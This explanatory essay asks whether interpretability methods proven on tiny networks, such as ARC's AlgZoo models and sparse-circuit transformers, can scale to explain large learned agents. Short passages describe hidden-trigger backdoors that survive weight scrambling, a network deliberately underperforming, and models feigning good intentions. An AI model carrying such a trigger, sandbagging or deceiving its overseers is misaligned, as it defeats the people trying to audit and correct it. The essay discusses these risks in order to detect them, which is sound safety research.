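# Can methods for explaining small algorithms be extended to large learned agents?

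## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns inputs into outputs by working out what its internal parts do. Even a task as small as finding the largest number in a list shows why the field is needed. A programmer can write a few lines of code that keep the first number, compare it with the next, keep the larger, and carry on to the end. Anyone who reads those lines can see that they will work on every list, and why. A neural network can learn the same task from examples and get it right almost every time, but training produces only a few thousand decimal numbers, without an explanation of why they work.

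In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible lists. The researchers had to take the networks apart to learn how they did it. They found that a network weighs all four numbers at once, instead of looping through them as a programmer's code would. The weight grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in value, and the network outputs the number with the most weight.

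The open question is whether researchers can produce explanations like that one for large learned agents, which are systems that choose actions over many steps and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Examples include game-playing systems and language models that browse, write code and run it. Safety researchers care because they want assurance about behaviour that may never appear in tests. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives "a model will never lie" as an example of the claims they hope to establish. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the need has become more immediate because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch less.

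### Networks and policies

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. The arithmetic is arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A neuron is one unit in a layer, with one activation at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, point out that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly and can record, silence or stimulate any neuron. They lack an account of why the arithmetic produces the network's behaviour.

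A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, using the same weights at every step and carrying a few activations forward as its memory. One example is small enough to work through by hand. It comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, released in January 2026. The task is to read two numbers and give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers means the smaller. The network has two neurons, A and B, both starting at zero. When a number x arrives, they update:

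new A = ReLU(B − A + x)

new B = ReLU(A − B − x)

At the end, the score for the first position is A − B, the score for the second is B − A, and the network picks the position with the higher score. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, A is 3 and B is 0 after the first input, and A is 2 and B is still 0 after the second. The scores are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, A ends up as the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B as the amount by which the first exceeds the second. ARC's researchers chose these ten weights by hand after studying a trained network with the same layout that makes about one mistake in 13,000.

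A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, for Gross and colleagues, numbers). Its attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and its MLP layers, blocks of neurons, process each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The networks that Gross and colleagues trained were about as small as transformers get, with one attention head and no MLP layer.

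A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's next action based on what it has observed so far. In a trained policy, the rule is a neural network. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to reward more likely. A language-model agent also has a policy, since the model takes in the task and the results so far and outputs the next command.

### Three kinds of small case

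Researchers test explanation methods on ordinary programs, compiled transformers, and tiny networks that have learned an algorithmic task, meaning one with an exact, known rule.

The code of an ordinary program already explains it, so the question is whether a general method can derive facts about the program's behaviour from the code without running it many times. A compiled transformer is one step closer to a learned network. Someone writes a program, and a compiler translates it into a transformer's weights. The result runs like any other transformer, but its algorithm is known. Researchers can check an interpretability tool's answer against that algorithm, which serves as the ground truth. ARC's hand-set pair of neurons provides the same kind of ground truth on a smaller scale.

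Tiny trained networks are different, because nobody chose their method. The researcher knows the rule of the task but not how the network follows it, which may be very different from what the rule suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but a small transformer learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which turns numbers into combinations of waves. Researchers recognised this strategy only in retrospect. For such networks, knowing the right answers does not give researchers the ground truth about the mechanism, which they still have to find.

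| | Size | Inputs | Steps of action | Correct account of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Often a few lines | Exactly specified | Usually one answer | The code |
| Compiled transformer | Usually small | Exactly specified | Usually one answer | The source program |
| Tiny trained network | 8 to 1,408 weights in AlgZoo | Random numbers, or every possible list | One answer | Unknown until someone works it out |
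| Large learned agent | Up to trillions of weights | Web pages, code, users' requests, game positions | Many, each affecting the next input | None agreed |

Large agents are harder to explain than small algorithms because of their size, and perhaps equally because of their inputs. Gross and colleagues could run their networks on all 16.8 million possible lists, and ARC tests its networks on numbers drawn from a bell curve, which a formula describes completely. No formula describes what people type into a chatbot. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC (2026) concedes that nobody can deduce how often users want homework help and how often they want relationship advice. Those frequencies have to be measured. An agent's actions also affect what it encounters next, so an explanation of one choice is not enough to predict the result of a hundred choices in a row.

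Large language models have no agreed account of their mechanism, and Anthropic's interpretability team introduces its own research by saying that nobody really knows how they work internally. Some agents do have a complete description in one sense. AlphaZero learned board games without a training set, and ARC observes that a random seed and a short program containing the games' rules and the learning algorithm are enough, in principle, to determine everything about it. But that program describes how to make the network, and a reader could use it to learn why the finished network chooses one move over another only by repeating the entire training run.

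### Features, circuits and how to test them

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents internally. Olah's example is the dog-head detector, which turns up reliably in networks that classify photographs. Correlation alone is weak evidence that a layer represents a feature. The layers just before the dog-head detector already represent snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head so well that a statistical test will detect a dog-head feature in a layer that doesn't have one yet.

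A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In a larger AlgZoo network, with 16 neurons and trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers, ARC noticed two neurons that take almost no input from the other fourteen. One holds, roughly, the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if all were negative). The other holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Their sum is the running maximum. The running maximum is a feature, and the two neurons with their connections are the circuit that computes it.

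Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network's activity to see what changes. In the two-neuron network, forcing A to zero at the last step leaves the answer right whenever the first number is larger. When the second is larger, both scores are zero, so they don't favor either answer. A is therefore needed only when the second number is larger. Gross and colleagues similarly deleted the part of their networks' attention calculation that depends on a number's place in the list. Accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, which is good evidence that order plays no part in the method.

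Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network really computes. The usual test is to ablate everything the explanation leaves out and check that the behaviour survives, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the missing parts. A lenient version replaces them with their average activity on examples of the task in question. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes a stricter version that uses averages over all the text the model was trained on. The most extreme version, from Gross and colleagues, gives the unexplained parts whatever values would do the most damage, which turns the test into a proof. Gao, who works at OpenAI and is optimistic about this research, writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures the field can devise.

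Superposition is the hypothesis that neural networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. This would explain why some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, which makes large networks hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. Each feature then interferes slightly with the readings of the other two, but this does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together.

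If networks do overlap features in this way, the remedy is to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. Given the two neurons above, it would ideally return the three separate features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports using sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from 2024. The paper acknowledges that superposition, though useful in practice, "still isn't that tested".

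Cammarata has since disputed it directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026. Cammarata argues that the classic evidence, including a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, was misread, and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the neurons. If either is right, researchers may have less need for a second network to make the neurons understandable.

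### What might carry over

Success on small cases could help with large agents in at least four ways, and one can succeed where another fails.

Particular findings might carry over if universality holds. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues made a comparison with biology. If every species had cells with entirely different organelles, studying cells in general would make little sense, and biologists might study only the few species they cared about most. Olah expects universality to hold to some extent, and points to simple edge-like patterns that appear in many vision networks.

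A tool developed on a small network can be used on a large one even when findings about the small network don't hold there. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents the history of the sparse autoencoder as an example. Anthropic researchers built a toy network and fed it data whose true features they knew, with more features than neurons. This setup resembled compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering many signals from few measurements, and a technique from that field, dictionary learning, became the tool that researchers now run on language models. It is harder to tell whether the tool's output is correct on a language model, because there are no known features to check it against, as there were in the toy network.

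Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation, even for small networks, and a standard that makes sense for a network with ten weights may not carry over to one with a trillion. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. For ARC, an explanation of a network amounts to an estimate of its performance deduced from its weights, and the deduction does not have to be readable by people. Gao wants features and circuits that people can understand. One reader of Gao's essay replied that people cannot fully understand a large model, because reality is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no human can hold it all in mind.

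Finally, the amount of computation has to remain practical. Checking one of the four-number networks on every list takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and a fifth number in the list would multiply that by about 80. Gross and colleagues used part of what they had learned about the mechanism to reduce the work to about 34 million operations, but they could then guarantee only that accuracy was at least 95.3%, when the true figure was 99.92%. The human effort has to remain practical too. The largest AlgZoo network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood in January 2026 had 32 weights. The next one it had worked on hard, the 16-neuron network with the running maximum inside it, has 432 weights, and ARC had not managed to explain it fully.

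## The view that one general method can explain any computation

ARC takes the most ambitious position on what can be explained, although it could not fully explain its own network of 432 weights. Its researchers think one general method could explain any trained network, because a network is a computation, and a computation that does something surprising does it for a reason. Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes machine learning systems as "not qualitatively different from other computational systems", only more complex. He bases ARC's plan on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, which he calls much riskier, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

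According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard for a human to read. A program would use it to calculate how the network behaves. When a reader asked what this would mean for a chess-playing network, Christiano answered that a good explanation would predict how often the network wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. If the network had stopped trying in some positions, the predicted chance of winning there would be lower, because the explanation would have to include whatever causes the losses, but it would never explicitly identify the cause as the network not trying. He expects chess networks to be about as hard to explain as language models, so game-playing agents may not be an easy intermediate step.

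### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

The method grew out of a habit of mathematicians, who often treat two events with no known connection as independent and multiply their probabilities. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) wanted to turn this habit into a formal procedure. Their main example is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. It is very hard to calculate directly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but treating the two events as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² pairs. Later discoveries can revise that estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

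Overlooking a single fact can also invalidate such an estimate. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. A subtler failure involves the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If we presume independence, it almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, but in fact it has none. This is because an algebraic rule turns any solution into a larger one, every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, and there are no small solutions to start from.

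ARC relies on reasoning that can fail badly because it considers proof too strict for large networks. A proof must put a limit on every possible interaction between a network's parts, including the ones that don't matter, and those limits add up. That is why the proof by Gross and colleagues that needed less computation guaranteed less accuracy than their network had. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports that a researcher visiting ARC analysed the same kind of network but estimated the leftover interactions instead of assuming the worst about them. The results came much closer to the true accuracy.

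### The bet that everything surprising has a reason

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates this with the digits of π. If 11% of them were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why, even if they never found a proof.

Christiano argues for the bet mostly from history. Simulating billiard balls or counting primes often gives a result that a first analysis did not predict. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for analysis and experiment to roughly agree. For example, Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1, and there is now a good heuristic argument for why. Neural networks are the obvious exception. Anyone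 can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems, but nobody can derive that rate from its weights. Christiano thinks it "very likely" that neural networks are an exception only because of their size.

ARC has tried to state this view precisely enough that it could be shown to be false. It considers reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a different string of 3n bits, and asks when no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. Random circuits almost never have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is about e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, that is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable short hint, but rejects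 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. ARC says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction.

The principle does not cover small coincidences. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and should happen 1% of the time. There are about a thousand such possibilities, so we'd expect around ten of them to come true for no reason.

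### One quantity, estimated in two ways

A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced from the structure of a computation, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the seen ones. For example, suppose a circuit takes three coin flips as inputs and outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Treating the two conditions as independent gives a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both conditions. The estimate of 1/16 is still mechanistic, but it misses the shared input. Once someone points that out, the estimator should return 1/8.

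ARC's *Mike's-Eye View*, by Michael Winer, compares this kind of estimate with sampling on a larger problem, finding the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) is +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. If S is the average of λ over the whole range, the share of numbers with an even count is (1 + S)/2.

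To estimate S by sampling, pick m numbers at random, work out λ for each, and take the average:

S ≈ (sum of the m values) / m

The mechanistic estimator starts from a default instead. Nothing obvious favours even counts over odd ones, so its guess for every λ(i) is zero, and so is its guess for S. It then works out λ for m numbers, which it may choose at random or simply take in order. Each result replaces one guess of zero with a known +1 or −1. The remaining guesses stay at zero, because the estimator has no reason to think that one number's factors say anything about another's. The total is therefore the same as before, but the estimator divides it by the size of the whole range:

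S ≈ (sum of the m values) / 2³⁰

Suppose that 520 of 1,000 numbers have an even count and 480 an odd one, so the values of λ add up to 40. Sampling gives S = 0.04, or a share of 52%. The mechanistic estimate is 0.00000004, or a share of 50.000002%. The calculations differ only in the divisor, which reflects what each method assumes about the billion or so unchecked numbers. Sampling assumes that they resemble the thousand that were checked. The mechanistic method assumes that λ averages zero and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated.

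If those assumptions hold, the mechanistic method is far more accurate than sampling. The average of 2³⁰ coin flips is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so an estimator that output zero without using any of the values would be off by about that much. Sampling a thousand numbers gives a typical error of about 0.03. But if λ were +1 everywhere, sampling would give the right answer, 1, and the mechanistic estimator would still give 0.000001. ARC accepts this, but claims that whenever such an assumption fails, some argument explains the failure, and the estimator will do well once it has that argument.

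Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero. Winer notes that the other assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ up to N grows hardly faster than √N, much like a sum of coin flips. The estimator needs no more independence than that. Nobody has proved comparable theorems about the weights of a language model.

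### The matching sampling principle

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good general estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. By 2025 ARC had the more practical target of doing at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

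The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible. Call a network's weights θ and the explanation, or advice, π. The network takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and the goal is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. The principle says that for every network design there is an estimator such that, for every choice of θ, there is some π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, with which the estimator meets three conditions at every tolerance ε:

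1. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. On average over random c, (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × the variance of the network's output over x.
3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator gets roughly the computing time of 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be no larger than the average squared error from 10,000 random samples. The context was added because π could simply contain the answer in an earlier version without it. Now π has to help answer randomly chosen questions, and there are too many of those for it to contain every answer.

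ARC defends the principle with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a naive analysis predicts 50%. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. Suppose that only the first ten bits affect the output, and that the missing 1% is due to chance among their 1,024 combinations. The advice given to a mechanistic estimator should then include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator can run the circuit on just the 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, it counts those and treats the rest as 50/50, which is still slightly better than sampling. ARC aims only to match sampling because some computations contain chance of this kind, and no insight can shorten the calculation. It expects an estimator that matches sampling in the worst cases to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

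The third condition is the weak point, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Ordinary random sampling already meets the other two conditions, so the principle would be almost empty without that word. Winer's working rule is never to assume that the behaviour you haven't seen resembles the behaviour you have, whether of the whole network, one neuron or some complicated object derived from them. *Competing with sampling* suggests a simpler check, whether the method avoids random sampling, but calls it not entirely correct. Winer's own example fails that check if the estimator picks its thousand numbers at random. Christiano and colleagues had already pointed out that banning randomness wouldn't be enough either, since a fixed list of random-looking inputs gives the same answer as true sampling and explains just as little. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on particular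 cases to get on with the work, but an outsider would still have trouble knowing what would refute the principle.

### Counting surprise

Beating sampling shows that an explanation is useful, but it doesn't show that the explanation is complete. For that ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of a phenomenon still looks like luck. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one. The definition is:

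total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of coincidences in it. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise.

The last gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND, but an OR gate gives TRUE three times in four. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, and the total falls to 107. The lower half of the circuit also mirrors the upper half. Checking the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits, and checking that every AND faces an OR takes 7. The lower half is therefore the exact opposite of the upper half. Since "this or its opposite" is always true, no surprise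 remains, and the total is 23 bits. A better explanation is unlikely, because whoever built the circuit chose the upper half at random and then copied it in negated form.

Checking each of the 256 cases would also have been a valid proof, but a poor explanation, because each check succeeds for no apparent reason. ARC calls a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. An explanation can meet this standard without being elegant. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the list itself may be the best explanation.

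The bit counts are partly a matter of choice, however. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that the designer chose between AND and OR with equal odds. If the designer had ten kinds of gate to choose from, the same observation would take more bits. ARC had not found a principled way to settle such choices when it published the method. It now works mostly with error for a given amount of computation, which is easier to measure.

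### From random networks to trained ones

ARC already has estimators that beat sampling on some networks with random weights, where there is little structure to find and no need for advice. Training adds structure, so the plan is for a program to monitor the training run, record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, and turn these records into advice for the estimator. The estimator would use the advice and a description of the inputs to calculate something that matters for safety, such as the chance of a catastrophic action. Developers would then train the network to reduce that number.

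ARC's best guess is that the advice should be some kind of compression. If weights have structure that would mislead an estimator, there should be a shorter description from which a computer can quickly rebuild them. The short program that determines AlphaZero would not be enough, because rebuilding the weights from it takes an entire training run. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls many of these thoughts "half-baked" because ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind. He thinks solving some simple cases would be a big step forward, and continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

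The inputs need separate treatment, and ARC is willing to learn about them from samples. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. The estimator uses the data to locate the centre, then calculates the network's average output over that curve mechanistically. This is more accurate than running the network on each sample and averaging the results. Winer defends using samples here, despite ARC's ban on them everywhere else, by arguing that training has optimised the network's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature that way. He makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. The distinction is even harder to maintain for agents, since much of what an agent reads results from its own earlier actions or was written by another AI system.

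### Scrambled weights

Cryptography raises a strong objection to any method that studies a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that it behaves the same, but no observer with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A network is a program, so someone could in principle scramble its weights this way.

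Suppose one program always outputs 1, and another outputs 0 on a single secret input and 1 on all others. After both are scrambled, no efficient analysis can tell them apart, so none can certify that the first is harmless. If the secret input were the signal for an agent to sabotage its user, no efficient analysis of the agent's finished weights could detect the danger.

ARC does not dispute this, but argues that someone must watch the training. The secret has to get into the weights at some point, and a program that follows every step can record it before it becomes unreadable. ARC formalizes this idea in a version of the matching sampling principle that it calls "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time, has access to the same random choices, and produces advice good enough for the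 estimator to match sampling on average. If explaining takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

This reply means that an inspector who receives only the finished weights of an agent could not count on the method, so its guarantees would depend on developers running the explainer from the start. The estimator also relies on the advice it is given, and selective advice can mislead even when all of it is true. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum of three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1. The sensible first estimate is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. ARC answers that its explainer would have to produce accurate estimates on average across training runs, so an adversary could not choose the arguments.

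The objection concerns the worst case. Ordinary training may not scramble weights as thoroughly as a cryptographer would, so a method that reads finished weights might still succeed on the networks people actually build. ARC plans for the worst case because it wants estimates that remain accurate even when a network has learned to deceive.

### The bet that explanations are affordable

The view now depends on whether the explainer can keep pace with training. One reader of Christiano's post called this a bet on P = NP, the idea that a computer can quickly find any solution it can quickly check. Christiano replied that the bet might well fail but has little to do with P = NP. In the train-and-explain version, the explainer can follow training as it builds hidden structure into the model, so it doesn't have to find that structure from scratch.

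His positive argument also comes from the history of mathematics. People found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, finds far more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. The history gives more reason to expect that explanations exist than that they can be found quickly. Chebyshev described his pattern in a letter, and many decades passed before anyone recognised the reason for it. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues guessed that a thorough investigation of a still unexplained pattern would probably succeed within months or perhaps years. That is fast for mathematics, but much slower than noticing a pattern in the primes, which can take an afternoon.

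Christiano puts the chance that this bet succeeds at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations to make estimates that sampling could never provide. He still thinks the work is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI reaches that level, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He says ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that success on the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

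## The view that circuit analysis can be built up from small models to large ones

ARC would accept an explanation that no person could read. Other researchers want people to understand the network. They plan to explain small networks rigorously, look for patterns that recur, and use those patterns to make the next larger size of network manageable.

The plan goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they made three claims they called speculative: features are the basic units of a neural network, weights connect features into circuits that people can study and understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks (the universality hypothesis).

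### Curves and dog heads

Their best example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron responds to curved lines at one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. An earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each later neuron. When an early detector and a later one share an orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve, so the later neuron responds most when the early detector finds a matching bit of edge at every point along it. When the orientations are opposed, the weights are negative. To test this explanation, the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow the same algorithm, and their version behaved much like the original. They said they didn't know what many of the smaller weights in the trained network were for.

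InceptionV1 also has separate detectors for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Each set suppresses the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues named this pattern "unioning over cases" and saw it elsewhere too. They thought such patterns, or motifs, might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it. Olah later made a similar point about families like the curve detectors. A huge database can be understandable because it is organised, and he hopes that large networks are organised too.

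Universality would extend the benefit from one network to others. By 2020, researchers had found curve detectors and one other simple feature in four different image networks, but they called this evidence anecdotal. If universality held in its strongest form, they imagined compiling a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly failed, they would have to study a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

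They also had a reason to start with small pieces even if universality failed. Claims about a small circuit can be clearly disproved, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. With enough effort, researchers might break claims about a whole model down into claims about its circuits.

Neurons with several unrelated meanings make circuits harder to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, their single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and researchers can't study any of them separately. They can try to separate the meanings in a trained network, with tools such as sparse autoencoders, or train networks that mix them less.

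### Twenty-six attention heads to name Mary

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) shows how complicated a circuit can be in an ordinary language model. The paper studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences in which one person hands something to another. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

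The method they found is easy to describe. The model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this to turn a third group's attention away from "John", and that group copies the remaining name to the output. But the full circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds, and not all of them fit this description. Two heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps so that the model is less confident when it's wrong. Backup heads copy the name only when the researchers disable the heads that normally do so. Disabling parts of a model, or ablation, is the main way to find out which ones matter, but here it changed which heads copied the name.

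Wang and colleagues did not explain the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed. Their circuit also failed the hardest of their tests.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that full understanding is worth pursuing even when less ambitious methods offer quicker rewards. He first supports this by comparing it with debugging. A programmer who looks for a fault by adding print statements learns a little about the program from each one, and can easily form the wrong picture. With a debugger, the same programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a network's mechanism would help most when its behaviour doesn't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as that a model is well-intentioned or that it is only pretending to be.

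His other reason is that understanding should outlast particular models. He expects the first AI with general human-level abilities to be very different from today's systems. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it runs has no idea when it will break again, and Gao thinks the same is true of safety methods that work for unknown reasons. A developer who knows why a method works has a better chance of keeping it working, or at least of noticing that it is about to fail.

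Gao expects rigorous work on small models to reveal recurring motifs, which researchers could then use to make their methods more efficient. He thinks they would learn a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2 from an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He doesn't claim that current methods can explain the most advanced models. On his argument, a method can be worth developing even if it will never work on a large model, especially if it assumes little about what researchers will find.

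The argument depends on how much of the larger model is built from the smaller one's motifs. GPT-2 might use the same motifs as GPT-1 for everything GPT-1 could do, but rely on unfamiliar structures for its new abilities. Safety researchers care most about new abilities, so the motifs could transfer well and still not explain the behavior those researchers most need to understand.

### Setting most of the weights to zero

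Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to take the first step in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. In ordinary models, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the team proposes that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, might be less tangled. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with hundreds of others.

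Training starts with all the weights in use. After every update, the training program keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. This reduction takes up the first half of training for most models, and the first 80% for the largest and sparsest. The program also limits activations, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at once.

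The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They gave every node an on-off switch, where a node is a single neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads, writes or directs its attention. An optimiser adjusted the switches to minimise

task error + c × number of nodes left on

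where c sets the price of keeping a node. Switched-off nodes stay at their average activity over all the training text. The target error was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The clearest result is a circuit that closes strings. In Python, text that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

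1. An early neuron becomes active at an opening quote of either kind.
2. Another neuron in the same layer is positive if the quote is double and negative if it is single.
3. When the string is about to end, an attention head looks back for the place where the first neuron was active. It ignores the text in between.
4. The head copies the second neuron's value from that place. A positive value makes the model choose a double quote, and a negative value a single one.

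The two neurons and the channels that the head uses have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this circuit. The researchers think someone could have worked out the circuit without knowing the task in advance, because there were so few other connections to rule out.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages that channel over all the text so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the cut-off is 0.15. In ten tokens of code, one bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model gets both cases right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its two brackets average only 0.1, and the model should mistake it for a flat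 list. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one.

Both tricks worked. The long lists caused errors in the full model as well as the pruned circuit, and in ordinary dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers predicted failures that they hadn't used to find the circuit.

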